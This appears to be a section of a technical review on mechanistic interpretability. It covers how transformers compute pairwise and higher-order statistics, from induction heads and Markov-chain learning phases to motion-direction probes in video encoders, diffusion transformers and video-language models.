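1. A previous-token head copies the identity of each token to the position after it, so the position of B also holds the information "the token before me was A".
2. At the second A, a later head compares the current token with these copies. The copy at B's position matches, so the head attends to B.
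3. The later head copies B's identity into its output, which raises the probability that B comes next.

Elhage and colleagues call the later head an induction head. Consider the sequence A B D A C A B A. The tokens after the first three As are B, C and B. Suppose the first head works perfectly, and the second gives a score of β to every position whose copied token is A and 0 to the rest. If it then outputs the tokens themselves, softmax produces these shares:

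| β | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.002 |

When β = 0, the output is the frequency of each token in the sequence. As β grows, the output approaches the frequencies of the tokens that followed A, which are ⅔ for B and ⅓ for C.

The computation is easier to see without softmax. Let each token's vector contain a 1 in that token's own slot and zeros elsewhere, so that the product of two vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The output is then

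out_t = β Σ_s (x_t · x_{s−1}) x_s

In the example, this gives 2β for B and β for C. The head counts pairs of neighbouring tokens in which the first is A. This count is a pairwise statistic of the sequence, but each term multiplies values from three positions, because the current token determines which pairs to count. So a network can use a statistic of lower order than the products it computes.

The two heads resemble a delay-and-compare circuit such as the correlator. The previous-token head acts as the delay, and the query–key score acts as the multiplication. The sum counts "A then B" separately from "B then A". But there is no mirror-image product to subtract, and the comparison can reach back any distance in the available text, while a correlator compares two fixed places at a fixed delay. The induction head also outputs a token rather than a direction.

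Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation on sequences of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics of language are useless in such text, much as pairwise correlations are absent from a glider, yet the induction heads attended to the right tokens. The weights agreed with the explanation too. The matrices that compare tokens had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected if they match a token with itself, and so did the matrices that copy tokens. (A software bug caused an error in the original diagram of the connections between the heads, which they later corrected.)

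However, success on repeated random text does not establish this mechanism. Elhage and colleagues mention that when position encodings are part of the token vectors, an induction head could instead use an earlier A's position to work out where the next token is. To tell the two mechanisms apart, a researcher has to examine or change the previous-token head.

Standard attention heads compare two positions in each score, so they need several layers to relate more. *Poly-attention* (2026) describes a wider family of attention mechanisms in which a single score can involve three or more positions. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ stand for positions, standard attention corresponds to x₁x₂, and other members of the family correspond to x₁x₂x₃ or x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₃x₁.

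### Measuring the use of pairs with order parameters

Physicists describe phase changes such as freezing with an order parameter, a number that is near zero in one phase and large in another. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) used order parameters to track when a small transformer starts to rely on pairs of neighbouring states.

Their sequences came from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The researchers drew K chains at random and trained two-layer transformers, with attention and feedforward steps, to predict the next state in their sequences. They also tested the networks on new chains. No statistic above second order can help the networks generalize to new chains, because only neighbouring states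 influence each other.

The networks could solve the task in four ways, which Gibson and colleagues call phases:

| Phase | How the network predicts | Previous-state parameter | Induction parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-point generalization | From how often each state occurs in the sequence | Low | Low |
| 1-point memorization | Identifies a training chain from these frequencies and uses its stored transitions | Low | Low |
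| 2-point generalization | From how often each state follows the current one in the sequence | High | High |
| 2-point memorization | Identifies a training chain from pairs of neighbours and uses its stored transitions | High | Low |

The previous-state parameter measures how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state. The induction parameter measures how selectively the second layer attends to states that followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Together they show whether the network uses pairs and whether it does so with an induction head. They cannot distinguish the two 1-point phases, so Gibson and colleagues also compared the network's predictions with those of an ideal predictor for each of the four strategies.

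All the networks began with 1-point generalization. What happened next depended on the number of training chains:

- Below about 94 chains, they began to memorize, first with single-state frequencies and then gradually with pairs.
- Above about 94, they switched abruptly to 2-point generalization when an induction head formed. Given enough training, they later memorized the chains and lost the ability to generalize.
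- Above roughly 7,000, they are expected to keep generalizing. This number is an extrapolation, and a second method gave about 5,000.

At 94 chains, 64 networks that differed only in their random starting point split into two groups, one that formed an induction head early and one that never did. As with the groups of flyvis networks, the same architecture and the same kind of data led to different mechanisms.

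Gibson and colleagues also intervened on the connections between components, replacing the signal along one connection at a time with its average over a batch of sequences and measuring how much the predictions changed. In the 2-point generalization phase, this revealed the two heads of the induction circuit and showed that much of the information passed through the first feedforward step.

The memorizing circuit's first layer also combines each state with the previous one, but its second layer averages over the whole sequence without matching anything. The first feedforward step must process each pair nonlinearly before the averaging, because an average of weighted sums of neighbouring states would contain only the frequencies of single states, just as a weighted sum of two sensors has no average preference for a direction. When the researchers replaced the averaged vector in one chain's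 sequence with the vector from another chain's sequence, the network predicted with the other chain's transitions.

Linear probes suggested that this averaged vector represents how likely each training chain is, not pair frequencies. Probing the vector for pair frequencies could therefore reveal little, even though the network used pairs to build it.

A low induction parameter does not prove that a network ignores the pair frequencies in its input. Gibson and colleagues forced the second layer to attend evenly to all positions, which rules out an induction head, and networks with large enough vectors could still generalize from pairs by averaging.

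### Why the induction head forms abruptly

Gibson and colleagues explain the sudden change with a simplified transformer that has only a few parameters. The two that matter during the change are δ, the extra score for the previous position in the first layer, and β, the score for a match in the second. Both start at zero, where attention is uniform and the expansion for nearly equal scores applies.

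Neither parameter helps much by itself. With δ = 0, the second layer compares the current state with an average of the past instead of a single previous state. With β = 0, the copied states don't affect where the second layer attends. The benefit comes mainly from the product βδ, which is tiny while both are small, so the network stays on a plateau. Once both parameters are large enough, the softmax sharpens attention quickly and the error drops.

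Two weak effects push the parameters in the right direction, and one of them has little to do with the final circuit. In a random chain, the next state is slightly more likely than usual to be the same as the state before the current one, so attending to the previous position helps a little even without matching. When Gibson and colleagues removed this effect by resampling the second-to-last state of each sequence, δ grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, as they had predicted.

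A small rise in previous-state attention is therefore weak evidence that a network already counts pairs. The theory also predicted how the plateau's duration depends on sequence length. The prediction held for standard transformers trained in a simple way, but more elaborate optimizers and position encodings changed the timing.

### Which orders a transformer learns first

Unlike Markov chains of this kind, language contains useful correlations beyond pairs. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) asked in which order a transformer learns these correlations. To find out, they built a network that generates texts with interactions among a limited number of tokens.

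The network uses factored attention, in which the weight between two positions is a learned constant that does not depend on the tokens there. One layer adds up contributions from the other tokens to predict a missing one. Each contribution links the missing token with one other, so the layer represents two-body interactions. To go further, the researchers stacked two layers and squared the numbers between them. If each token is a single number, the prediction for token x₀ is

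y₀ = Σⱼ aⱼ·xⱼ + Σⱼ aⱼ·(Σₖ bⱼₖ·xₖ)²

where b contains the first layer's weights and a the second's. The first sum comes from a connection that skips the first layer. Expanding the square gives products xₖ·xₗ, each of which links two known tokens with the missing one. This makes a three-body interaction.

Such an interaction can exist without any pairwise one, as in the converging glider, where x₀ = x₁·x₂ and all values are +1 or −1. One layer can then only guess x₀, but two layers can use

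½(x₁ + x₂)² − 1 = x₁·x₂

Each additional layer squares the result again and doubles the number of known tokens in a product. With n layers, the network can represent interactions among up to 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 tokens, which is 3 for two layers, 9 for four and 33 for six.

Rende and colleagues first tested this on artificial sequences with known four-body interactions. A one-layer network matched the accuracy of the best two-body model, a two-layer network matched that of the best three-body model, and a three-layer network recovered the full four-body interactions. During training, the three-layer network's accuracy plateaued first at the two-body level and then at the three-body level.

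For real language, they used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. They trained factored networks with two, four and six layers on it and used each to produce a limited copy, or clone, of the data:

1. Take 620 stories from the test set.
2. Hide one token and let the factored network propose a replacement.
3. Accept or reject the replacement according to how probable the network finds the new text.
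4. Repeat for the other tokens until the procedure has gone through each text 20 times.

The clones preserve interactions up to the chosen order. The three-body clone is barely grammatical, with phrases such as "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball".

Rende and colleagues then trained a standard four-layer transformer on the original stories and tested it on the clones during training. If the network has learned only low-order interactions, it should do about equally well on all the clones. When it learns higher-order interactions, it should improve only on the clones that contain them.

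The errors on all the clones fell together for about the first 6,000 training steps. The error on the three-body clone changed little after about 10,000 steps, and the error on the nine-body clone levelled off after about 30,000. The error on the 33-body clone was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps. The results were similar for WikiText-103 (a collection of Wikipedia articles) and for a small GPT-style model that predicts the next token. In that model, the errors on low-order clones levelled off within the first 500 steps.

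This is good evidence that these transformers learn low-order interactions first. The test uses only the network's predictions, so it can't show which components compute the interactions. The clones could also contain leftover correlations from the original stories. Rende and colleagues name this as their main limitation, although clones made with 70 passes instead of 20 gave similar results. Their definition of order counts the token being predicted, so a three-body interaction corresponds to a product of two input tokens.

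### Pairwise statistics in the early weights

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, offer a theory of why pairs come first. They calculated how the weights of an attention-only transformer change early in training on ordinary text, when the weights start close to zero. At this stage, simple statistics of the text determine them:

| Part of the network | Statistic it reflects | Growth with the number of training steps |
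|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | How often one token directly follows another | In proportion |
| Value matrices | These pairs, combined with how often one token occurs anywhere before another | Squared |
| Query–key matrices and position scores | Combinations of the same statistics | Fourth power |

The output matrix therefore learns about neighbouring tokens while the scores are still close to zero and attention is almost uniform. All layers start with the same formulas and differ only later.

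The formulas predict a language model's weights from counts in the training text, which is rarely possible. Im and colleagues report that the learned weights matched the predictions closely, even somewhat past the early stage of training covered by their proof. But the proof applies only to simple gradient descent and networks without feedforward steps. A match early in training also does not show which statistics the network relies on once it has learned more complicated patterns.

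### Describing predictions by counts of short sequences

A sequence of N tokens is called an N-gram, and the number of times it occurs in a text is a correlation of order N. To count "the tired dog", one can multiply three numbers at each position in the text and sum the products. The first number is 1 if the token at that position is "the" and 0 otherwise. The other two are defined the same way for "tired" and "dog" at the next two positions.

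In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) examined how well such counts describe a trained transformer's predictions. Nguyen's rules use up to seven of the most recent tokens. For each token, a rule either keeps it, drops it or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. After "the tired dog", one rule matches the whole phrase and another matches "the", then any token, then "dog". Each rule predicts the next token from what followed matching phrases in the training data.

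For every prediction of a transformer with 160 million parameters, Nguyen selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The table shows how often the selected rule and the transformer had the same most likely token, on TinyStories texts that were not used for training:

| Tokens of context | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest of all rules (percent) | 30.0 | 44.8 | 54.3 | 62.4 | 68.8 | 74.0 | 78.0 |
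| Closest rule without gaps or wildcards (percent) | 30.0 | 44.4 | 52.2 | 57.9 | 61.5 | 63.8 | 65.6 |
| Longest recent phrase found in the training data (percent) | 30.0 | 42.5 | 48.7 | 52.7 | 54.6 | 55.9 | 56.7 |

The highest figure rose to 79 percent with another measure of closeness. It was 68 percent for a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on Wikipedia.

The first two rows depend on choosing a rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, so a larger set of rules has more chances to match it. Only the last row uses a method fixed in advance, and it reaches 56.7 percent. Nguyen partly addresses this by measuring the distance between the full probability distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The average distance to the closest rule fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so the larger sets of rules describe the predictions better. But Nguyen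 calls the rules descriptions, not explanations, because they give no way to predict which rule will fit a new case.

The change during training agrees with the findings of Rende and colleagues. The transformer's predictions first moved closer to rules of every length. Later they moved away from rules with four or fewer tokens of context but kept approaching those with six or seven.

These counts describe correlations from the training data that the network has stored in its weights. An induction head picks up correlations in the text it is currently processing, which Nguyen's rules don't cover. A fit to either kind of statistic can also be a coincidence, because several rules often predict the same token. Changing the input is a more direct test. If the closest rule for "the tired dog" has a wildcard in place of "tired", replacing "tired" with "brown" should barely change the prediction,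 but replacing "dog" should change it noticeably.

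## Motion direction in the activations of video transformers

A video encoder is a transformer whose tokens are pieces of a clip instead of words. Its attention heads multiply activations from different positions, as a language model's do, but the positions differ in space as well as time. Researchers have studied these networks mainly with probes, tuning curves and interventions. Their results show roughly where motion direction becomes available in the network, but not yet which products of activations compute it.

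### Space–time patches

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied two encoders, V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2. V-JEPA 2 is trained to predict the activations for hidden parts of a clip, VideoMAE-v2 is trained to reconstruct the missing pixels, and neither is trained to report motion.

V-JEPA 2 cuts a clip into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each two frames deep. A 16-frame clip at 224 by 224 pixels becomes a grid of 14 by 14 patches at 8 time steps, or 1,568 patches. A linear map then turns the 1,536 colour values in each patch into a vector, which has 1,024 numbers in the smallest version that Joseph and colleagues tested.

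A single patch therefore contains pixels from two frames. If two sensors lie within the same patch, its pixels include all four signals of the energy model, A and B from the later frame and A′ and B′ from the earlier one. The linear map can form sums such as A′ + B, and the first feedforward step can turn these sums into products. The encoder could thus detect direction in its first layer without comparing that patch with any other. This works only for motion small enough to appear in the same patch in both frames. For larger or longer movements, attention has to combine information from different patches.

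Two kinds of test clip could separate these routes. Showing frames 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5 removes all motion within patches and keeps the motion between them. Showing frames 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 makes all the time steps identical, so only the motion within patches remains.

### How attention could measure a displacement

The following sketch illustrates how attention could measure motion between time steps. Researchers have not found this circuit in a trained encoder.

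1. **Match.** A head compares the appearance of a patch with that of every patch at the previous time step.
2. **Fetch.** The head returns the average position of those earlier patches, weighted by how well they match.
3. **Subtract.** The network subtracts this position from the patch's own position.

Suppose a ball moves from patch 5 to patch 6 in a row of 14, so the true displacement is +1. The head gives a score of β to patch 5 at the earlier time step and 0 to the other 13 patches.

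| β | Weight on patch 5 | Fetched position | Estimated displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 7.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 6.72 | −0.72 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 5.22 | +0.78 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 5.01 | +0.99 |

When β is small, the estimate has the wrong sign, because the head averages over the whole row and the middle of the row is to the right of the ball. A head that attends only to the same position and its two neighbours avoids this error. Let u_p(t) be the appearance vector of patch p, and let each score be β times the product of two appearance vectors. If the scores are nearly equal, the estimated displacement is about

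(β/3)·[u_p(t)·u_{p−1}(t−1) − u_p(t)·u_{p+1}(t−1)]

The first product is large if the content came from the left, and the second is large if it came from the right. The sum of these differences along the row equals a sum of correlators, apart from the patches at the ends. When β is large, higher-order products also contribute.

The second step requires the value vectors to contain position information. V-JEPA 2 uses rotary encodings, which affect the attention scores but do not add position information to the values, so the values would have to get it some other way.

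Some trained heads match moving content. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) calculates a displacement map for each head of a video generator. Heads that specialize in comparing frames follow the motion of objects and backgrounds more accurately than heads that specialize in relations within a frame. *Targeted Adaptation of World-Action Models via Interaction and Motion Heads* (2026) does the same for a network that controls a robot, and compares each head's displacements with optical flow. The comparison uses only the angle between the two displacements, so a head can score well even if it gets the speed wrong. One of the 48 best-aligned heads closely tracks a moving robot arm, while a random head from the same layer produces disorganized displacements.

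In both studies, the researchers calculated the displacements from the attention weights, so the maps are evidence for the matching step but not for the other two steps.

### Where probes can decode direction

Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling across a floor, viewed from above. The clips combined 8 directions, 7 speeds from 1 to 7 metres per second and 7 starting positions. At each layer, they averaged the activations over all patches and trained linear probes to predict the ball's speed or the sine and cosine of its direction.

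Speed was decodable from the earliest layers. Direction became reliably decodable only about a third of the way up, at layer 8 of 24 in the smallest V-JEPA 2. The larger versions and the largest VideoMAE-v2 showed the same pattern. At about the same depth, probes on V-JEPA 2 began to distinguish physically possible from impossible clips, such as ones in which an object vanishes. Their accuracy rose from about 50 percent, which is chance, to between 85 and 95 percent.

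The two abilities appear together but do not seem to share activations. The direction probes and the possible-or-impossible probes used axes that overlapped no more than random axes would.

Speed may appear earlier because it does not require comparing different places. A ball of fixed size and brightness changes more pixels per frame when it moves faster, so the sum of the squared brightness changes at each point indicates speed. It does not indicate direction, because each square multiplies a sensor's signal by itself. Since little else varied between the clips, the early speed probes may have measured the amount of change rather than velocity.

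The result for acceleration has a similar problem. Acceleration was also decodable early, and Joseph and colleagues conclude that the encoders do not need to compute velocity first. But in their acceleration clips, the ball always started at rest and accelerated steadily for the same length of time. Its average speed was therefore proportional to its acceleration, so a probe could have predicted acceleration from a speed signal.

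The layers before layer 8 already contain direction signals, but these are fragmented and tied to particular locations. Between layers 7 and 8, individual patches begin to carry enough information for a probe to decode direction from each one. Around the same depth, a probe trained on one half of the frame starts to work on the other half.

So the change at layer 8 is partly a change in how available motion direction is, and the network may compare frames in an earlier layer. If the 8-metre floor roughly fills the frame, the ball moves between about 1 and 9 pixels per frame. Part of its edge will then often stay within the same patch for both frames, so the first layer could detect its local motion.

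### When position gives direction away

A probe can sometimes predict direction without any comparison across time, because a ball that moves right tends to end up on the right. In Joseph and colleagues' clips, the ball started somewhere in a 4-metre square and travelled up to 4.7 metres. At speeds of 4 metres per second or more, its final position alone distinguishes leftward from rightward motion.

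Kim, Kim and Choi (2026), in *V-JEPA-LM*, show how strong such cues can be. They paired each of 1,200 clips of people handling objects with its mirror image and trained linear probes to distinguish the two directions of motion. They repeated this with clips played forwards and backwards. One encoder they compared was SigLIP, which processes each frame separately.

| Encoder | Direction of motion (percent correct) | Forwards or backwards (percent correct) |
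|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 97.4 | 65.3 |
| VideoMAE | 95.7 | 65.1 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, smaller version | 98.8 | 80.8 |

The probe almost always identified the direction of motion from SigLIP's activations, even though they contain no comparison between frames. According to Kim and colleagues, the object's position at the first time step was enough to predict the direction. Playing a clip backwards is a stricter test because both versions contain the same frames, although a probe with access to the frame order can still do better than chance.

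Kim and colleagues also measured how the activations themselves changed. If z is the activation for a clip and z′ is the activation for its mirror image, with the patches lined up, they calculate

common part = ½(z + z′)

change = ½(z − z′)

This resembles the earlier split of a kernel into symmetric and antisymmetric parts. The researchers then measured how consistently the change pointed the same way across clips, on a scale where 1 means identical changes and about 0.001 is expected by chance. For mirrored clips, the consistency was 0.0014 in SigLIP, 0.045 in VideoMAE, and 0.031 and 0.074 in two sizes of V-JEPA 2.1. The video encoders therefore contain a component that changes with direction similarly across clips, though most of the change is specific to each clip.

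Linear probes work on video transformers much as they do on small networks, but they need a control, such as a frame-by-frame encoder tested on the same clips. Comparing the probes' accuracy with the control's is better evidence of motion processing than the probes' accuracy alone. A system may also not use the information that a probe recovers. *Which Way Did It Move? (2026)* reports 99.8 percent probe accuracy for the vision encoder of a video-language model that fails to answer questions about direction.

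### A ring of tuned units

To measure direction tuning, Joseph and colleagues fitted the activation of each feedforward unit, at each patch position and time step, with

activation = β₀ + β₁·cos θ + β₂·sin θ

where θ is the direction of the ball. The angle of the vector (β₁, β₂) is the unit's preferred direction. At layer 8, most units were tuned to direction, and their preferred directions covered the full circle. Plotted together, the vectors formed a ring. In the first layer the tuning was sporadic and disorganized, and the researchers found no comparable ring for speed.

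Neuroscientists describe direction-selective cells in the visual cortex in a similar way, but the fits are harder to interpret here because the ball's position is correlated with its direction. Late in a clip, a patch on the right side of the frame contains the ball mostly when the ball is moving right, so a unit that only detects the ball would appear tuned to rightward motion there. This may exaggerate how many units are selective for motion. It can't easily explain why the ring is absent from the first layer, because ball detectors would appear tuned in that layer too.

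The formula also allows only one peak. *Self-organized MT Direction Maps Emerge from Spatiotemporal Contrastive Optimization* (2026) uses the more traditional test of gratings drifting in 16 directions. In a layer modelled on a motion area of the monkey brain, about 72 percent of units were strongly direction-selective. The average tuning curve also had a smaller peak, about 0.3 in size, at the opposite direction, which a single cosine would miss. Gratings that fill the frame also show every patch the same pattern, so direction can't be inferred from an object's position.

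In a transformer, researchers also have to decide what counts as a unit. *IRIS* (Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for transformers that process still images. Rotating the vectors passed between layers, and adjusting the weights to compensate, would change the tuning curve of a single number in those vectors but not what the network computes, so that curve has no special meaning. Feedforward units do not have this problem, because each passes through its own nonlinear function. Joseph and colleagues' choice of feedforward units is therefore sound.

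Mohan and colleagues measured each unit's tuning to the orientation of gratings at five stripe widths and kept the most selective curve. Picking the best of five makes even an untuned unit look more selective, so they shuffled the orientation labels many times, picked the best of five after each shuffle, and counted a unit as tuned only if its real score exceeded 95 percent of the shuffled scores. In their plots of preferred direction, Joseph and colleagues keep the best fit when several patch positions give similar preferences, so the same correction would improve those plots.

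We can therefore use tuning curves on transformers, but they are less informative there than in a small network. In the recurrent network trained on motion-sensitive neurons, noise analysis recovered the filters that produce a unit's tuning. By layer 8 of V-JEPA 2, a unit's activation may depend on all 1,568 patches through attention weights that change with every clip, so its tuning curve reveals little about the products that determine the activation.

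### Suppressing attention and steering direction

Joseph and colleagues found unusually local attention heads at the depth where direction becomes available. To test whether direction depends on them, they zeroed attention to nearby patches in those layers and rescaled the remaining weights. The table shows the effects on several probes. An R² below 0 means a probe does worse than always predicting the average.

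| Attention suppressed | Direction (R²) | Direction from single patches (R²) | Possible or impossible (percent correct) | ImageNet photographs (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.72 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Up to 7 patches away in space | 0.93 | 0.30 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Up to 3 steps away in time | 0.83 | 0.41 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Up to 6 steps away in time | 0.80 | 0.24 | 50.8 | 25.6 |
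| Combined: 3 patches and 1 step | 0.14 | Below 0 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

The combined suppression nearly eliminated direction decoding but barely affected photograph classification, so it did not just damage the whole network. Direction decoding depends in some way on attention to nearby patches at this depth.

It is harder to tell which connections matter. As the researchers describe the method, suppressing attention up to 6 steps away would leave only the connections between the first and last time steps. Yet R² remained 0.80, while the combined suppression, which should leave many more connections, reduced it to 0.14. The labels in their table indicate that the single suppressions preserved attention along the other dimension, so they may have kept some nearby connections that the combined one removed. Suppressing the same number of distant connections would be a useful control.

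In a second intervention, Joseph and colleagues tried to change the encoded direction. They trained a direction probe, removed the axes it used from the activations, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until new probes failed, by which point they had removed dozens of axes. They then adjusted the activations along these axes so that the probes would indicate a chosen direction.

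Changing the axes of one probe left an average error of more than 80° from the target, about the same as making no change. Changing the axes of all the probes reduced the error to less than 0.5°, but a small error is expected because the method solves for activations that make these same probes indicate the target.

The researchers also ran a stricter test, using a new probe trained on different clips. Its average error fell from 82.9° to 11.9° when they adjusted the activations along the axes of 20 probes, but stayed above 50° when they used one to five. The activations therefore encode direction redundantly along many axes, and changing a few leaves the other copies intact. This test does not measure whether later layers respond to the change, because the new probe was only a readout of the adjusted activations.

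The interventions indicate roughly where direction becomes available and that it depends on nearby attention, but they don't identify the products that compute it. The encoder could detect motion within two-frame patches and use attention to spread the result, or it could match patches across time steps as in the sketch. Either way, it could rely on pairwise products, triple products or both. The clips with repeated frames could distinguish detection within patches from matching across time steps, and gliders could test for triple products.

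### Matching points in video generators

Researchers have examined the matching step more directly in video diffusion transformers, which generate a clip by starting with noise and gradually removing it. Nam, Son and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Temporal Correspondences from Video Diffusion Transformers*, introduced a method called DiffTrack. They mainly studied CogVideoX-2B, which has 30 layers and which they ran for 50 denoising steps:

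1. Generate 100 clips from text prompts, half with moving objects and half with a camera moving through a static scene.
2. Choose points in the first frame and follow them with CoTracker, a separate tracking program.
3. At each layer and denoising step, take the query at a point's starting position and find the position in each later part of the clip whose key matches it best.
4. Count the match as correct if it is within 8 pixels of CoTracker's position.

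They also matched the features that come out of each attention layer. Query–key matching was consistently more accurate, and the same was true in three other video generators. They suggest that queries and keys mainly represent structure, which helps to locate the same physical point. The value vectors contain more detail about appearance, which can obscure the match when it is mixed into the features. Matching queries with queries or keys with keys was also less accurate than matching queries with keys, which is the comparison attention makes.

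Matching was concentrated in a few layers. Layer 17 was the most accurate, matching 63.5 percent of points correctly in the object clips at the last denoising step. Averaging the match scores over all layers at that step reduced accuracy to about 17 percent. Averaging over all denoising steps at layer 17 reduced accuracy to about 15 percent, partly because matching is poor while the clip is still mostly noise.

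Nam and colleagues ranked layers by a measure that combined accuracy, confidence and total attention to other frames, and layers 13, 17 and 21 ranked highest. They used all three because some layers made confident but wrong matches, attending to the same location in every frame. Others matched points accurately but gave about half of their attention to the text prompt, so their matches had less influence on the clip.

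The matches also work on real video. On the 30 clips of the DAVIS tracking benchmark, CogVideoX-2B had an average accuracy of 46.3 percent over five error thresholds, compared with 42.1 percent for DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images. CogVideoX-2B normally compresses four frames into one time step, which blurs the timing of a match. Its accuracy was only 26.9 percent before the researchers changed its input by giving each frame its own time step, repeating the first frame in every segment and spacing out the frames within each segment.

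To use these findings, the researchers set attention between frames to zero in layers 13, 17 and 21 to generate a second, degraded prediction, then guided the model away from that prediction. Viewers preferred the motion in the guided clips 85 percent of the time. They also preferred the guided clips for overall quality (87 percent) and for following the prompt (81 percent), so the layers' effect isn't specific to motion.

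DiffTrack provides the clearest evidence in this section of particular cross-time products in a large video model, because the query–key scores multiply activations from two time steps. But matching an object across frames does not by itself imply that the model computes the object's direction of motion. A generator can keep an object's appearance consistent by finding the object in another frame and copying information from it, without subtracting the two positions.

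### Camera motion and intuitive physics

Musa, Forghani and colleagues (2026, *What, Where, and How*) also probed V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 for 15 kinds of camera movement, such as panning left, tilting up and zooming in. They averaged the activations over all patches and trained a linear classifier at each layer on real clips. They measured performance as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a clip with the movement than to one without it. Chance is 50 percent.

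| Encoder | Camera movement (AUC, percent) |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 Large | 91.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 Giant | 90.2 |
| VideoMAE-v2 Giant | 93.8 |

The best layers were usually 60 to 70 percent of the way up, but much of the information was already available at 20 percent. That is earlier than Joseph and colleagues found for the direction of a ball. The difference may come from averaging over patches. A moving camera shifts the whole image, so local motion signals from many patches can add up, whereas a small ball affects only a few patches. Joseph and colleagues describe early signals tied to location, which would fit both results.

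These tasks also do not isolate direction. A classifier for panning left can score well by detecting any panning, unless many of the other clips pan right.

The two studies appear to disagree about intuitive physics. Musa and colleagues could not distinguish possible from impossible clips above chance at any layer, but they used IntPhys 2, a newer dataset with more varied scenes than the original IntPhys, which Joseph and colleagues used. The encoders may handle only simple violations, or their information about complex scenes may not be linearly decodable. The evaluation may also have contributed, because some reported training scores are far below chance, with one at 26 percent, while a lack of information would give scores near 50 percent.

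Musa and colleagues then followed the activations of V-JEPA 2 Large through individual clips, averaging over the patches at each time step. In the middle layers, the activations traced a smooth curve that followed the camera's position. Moving the activations along this curve kept them closer to real ones from the clip than moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve. This is largely expected, since they fitted the curve to those same activations. The camera also moved steadily in these clips, so the curve could represent either camera position or elapsed time. A clip in which the camera stops or reverses halfway would distinguish the two.

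## From encoded direction to the model's output

A probe can find direction in a video encoder's activations, and a video-language model's answers can reveal whether the network uses it. An encoder alone gives no such answers. A video-language model consists of a vision encoder, a projector, and a language model. The projector is a small network that converts the encoder's activations into vectors the language model can process, and the language model then answers questions about the clip.

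### Decodable direction, wrong answers

*Which Way Did It Move?* tests video-language models on clips of a single object moving left, right, up or down at constant speed. It uses four sets of 6,000 clips, one for each combination of object (plain shapes or cut-out photographs) and background (artificial or photographed). The four answer choices appear in random order, so no letter always stands for the same direction.

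| Model | Shapes on artificial backgrounds (percent correct) | Cut-outs on photographed backgrounds (percent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 27.6 | 25.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-72B | 36.5 | 29.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.6 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1 | 50.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 66.6 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.5 | 51.1 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to current ones.

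To find out where direction gets lost, the researchers trained linear probes at successive stages of LLaVA-Video-7B, using the clips of plain shapes:

| Source of the prediction | Percent correct |
|---|---|
| Probe on the vision encoder | 99.8 |
| Probe on the projector | 96.5 |
| Probe on the language model, at the positions of the video frames | 98.1 |
| Probe on the language model, at the last position before the answer | 95.3 |
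| The model's own answers | 27.6 |

A probe can still decode direction at the position that produces the answer. In all nine models probed there, the probe was at least 31 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers.

Changing the prompt hardly improved the model's accuracy. It rose to only 34.7 percent when the researchers wrote "Up", "Down", "Left" and "Right" along the edges of the frames and asked the model to reason step by step. Accuracy was 27.8 percent when direction words replaced the answer letters, and 19.7 percent when the model answered in free text. The researchers conclude that the model represents direction but fails to connect it to the right words. They also estimate that at most 0.91 percent of the questions in the model's video training data require knowing a direction of motion.

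The probes may instead be computing the direction themselves. LLaVA-Video's encoder is a version of SigLIP, which cannot compare frames. But it can encode where the object is in each frame, and a probe that receives the encodings of all the frames can compare the positions. If the object's horizontal position is 3 in the first frame and 8 in the last, the probe only has to calculate 8 − 3 = +5. A weighted sum is enough because the encoder has already computed position from brightness, which is the nonlinear step.

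The activation at the last token before the answer is a single vector, so the language model must have gathered information from several frames there. But that vector could still contain the first and last positions separately, with the probe doing the subtraction. The model may therefore never compute direction in a form that its later layers can use. The failure with direction words fits this explanation as well as it fits the researchers' own.

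### What training repaired

The researchers then trained the model on 100,000 questions about artificial clips of moving shapes. They kept the encoder frozen and updated only the projector and a small set of weights added to the language model. Accuracy on new clips of the same kind rose from 27.6 to 99.7 percent, so the encoder was already supplying enough information to answer the questions.

The improvement carried over only partly to other clips. On cut-outs against photographed backgrounds, accuracy was 61.0 percent, and a probe at the model's last position was still 12.1 points more accurate. To find out why, the researchers calculated a vector for each direction by subtracting the average activation for all clips from the average for clips moving that way. In the late layers, each direction's vectors were closely aligned across the four sets but shorter for the more complex clips.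 Stretching the activations along these vectors to the length found for simple clips raised accuracy on the cut-outs by 15.5 points.

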